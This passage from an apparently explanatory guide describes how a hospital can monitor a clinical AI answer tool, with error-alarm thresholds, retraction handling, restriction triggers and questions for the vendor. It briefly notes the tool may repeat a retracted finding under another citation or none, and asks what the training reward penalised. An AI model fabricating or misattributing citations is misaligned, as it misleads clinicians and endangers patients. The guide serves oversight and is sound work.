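| 2% (no change) | 10 | 0.3% |
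| 3% | 15 | 12% |
| 4% | 20 | 53% |
| 6% | 30 | 98% |

With no real change, this alarm would go off about once in six years. But if errors cluster within answers as much as in the acceptance-test example, false alarms would occur in roughly 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. That rate is tolerable if an alarm leads to a review rather than an automatic shutdown.

The alarm should count only confirmed errors. A checker that wrongly flags 4% of sound claims would add about 20 false flags a week to the 10 real ones, so an alarm that counted every flag would go off nearly every week.

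The table also shows that a weekly alarm is slow to detect a small rise, taking about eight weeks on average if the true rate is 3%. A second alarm, set at 58 or more errors in four weeks (40 are expected), would detect that rise in about 63% of four-week periods.

When an alarm goes off, the reviewer first looks for a common cause, such as one outdated guideline behind a dozen bad claims, and then draws a second sample of 500. Neither alarm is suited to detecting rare, serious failures. If 1% of answers were dangerous, a week's 63 answers would have less than a 50% chance of including any. The hospital should investigate every dangerous answer individually.

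### Changes to the product and retracted papers

A product can change without the buyer knowing. OpenEvidence had no version number, so Feng and colleagues could identify the version they tested only by its date. In the NOHARM study, one company asked for a repeat test because it had been updating its product during the first one.

The contract should require the vendor to notify the hospital before changing the model, the prompts or the way the index works. The hospital then runs the old and new versions on the same questions and reads every answer that differs in a dose, a warning or a refusal. The hospital can't retest each time a new paper enters the index, so the weekly sample has to cover routine additions. It should retest when the index gains or loses a whole source, such as a publisher's journals.

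Retractions need a faster process. PubMed marks retracted papers, so the vendor's software can compare the index with those records every day and remove any matches. Three further steps are easy to forget:

1. Search past answers for the paper, and tell the clinicians who received a recommendation based on it.
2. Look for guidelines and reviews in the index that relied on it, and have a clinician decide whether their advice still stands.
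3. Ask the tool the same questions again. The model may have learned the finding in training and repeat it with another citation, or none.

The same steps work when a new guideline replaces an old one. A hospital can test the vendor's process by asking about a trial that a journal retracted a month ago.

### Clinician reports, and when to restrict the tool

Every answer should have a button for reporting a problem. Pressing it should save the question, the answer, the passages, the time and the version, since the tool may answer differently an hour later. A pharmacist should grade each report by the harm the answer could have caused, using the severity grades from the acceptance test, and tell the clinician who sent it what was done about it, because people tend to stop reporting when nobody replies.

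A tool can be unsafe even when doctors report few errors, because a doctor may notice a citation to the wrong drug but is unlikely to notice a missing warning. In NOHARM, most of the severe errors were omissions. The person who reviews answers each week should therefore also check a few dosing answers against clinicians' lists of what those answers should include.

The hospital should decide in advance what will make it restrict the tool, and who can give the order at night or on a weekend. These triggers are illustrative:

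| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| 20 or more confirmed unsupported claims in a weekly sample | Review within two working days and draw a second sample |
| The second sample also reaches 20 | Block dosing and treatment questions, or show only the list of sources, until the vendor fixes the cause |
| One answer that could have caused death or lasting injury | Block that type of question the same day, and warn users |
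| A change of model, prompts or index without notice | Treat the product as untested and restrict it until a retest passes |
| Serious failures in several types of question, or a vendor that can't find the cause | Switch the tool off |
| No monitoring data for two weeks | Restrict the tool until the data return |

Switching off a tool also carries risk. Physicians in the NOHARM study wrote better plans when they could use AI, and doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases. Some clinicians will also turn to another chatbot on their phones. A hospital that restricts a tool should name a replacement, such as a conventional reference work or its drug information service. Restricting one type of question is usually better than a full shutdown.

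### What to ask the vendor

The hospital should put these questions in writing before it signs, and make the important answers part of the contract.

1. What was the model rewarded for in training, and which checker gave the reward? Did the reward penalise missing warnings and wrong guesses?
2. What were the fabrication rate, answer length, claims per answer and searches per question before and after that training? What did a checker that played no part in training find?
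3. How does the company define its support or hallucination rate? Does the rate count claims that no passage addresses, and is it per claim or per answer?
4. How often does the tool decline to answer, and how often is it right to decline?
5. Who wrote the list of points for testing omissions, and how many critical warnings did the tool miss?
6. Which model will answer our clinicians? Is it the one in the advertised test results, and did researchers test it through the same screen?
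7. Which journals and guidelines does the index contain for our country and specialties, and does the tool read full papers or only abstracts?
8. How soon does a retracted paper or replaced guideline leave the index, and who tells the clinicians who relied on it?
9. How much notice will we get of changes, and can we keep the old version while we test the new one?
10. Can we have an API and weekly logs, including the retrieved passages?
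11. Who paid for each study of the product, and who chose the questions?
12. If the product carries advertising, can an advertiser affect which sources or drugs appear in an answer?
13. What intended use has the company stated to regulators, and how does the tool handle urgent questions that fall outside it?

A vendor may refuse to disclose the reward used to train its tool, on the grounds that it is a trade secret. The hospital can still measure unsupported claims, citations and omissions in the tool's answers, so it need not abandon the purchase over that refusal alone. It should abandon the purchase if the vendor also refuses to provide logs and advance notice of changes, because the hospital would then have no reliable way to detect that the tool had become worse.
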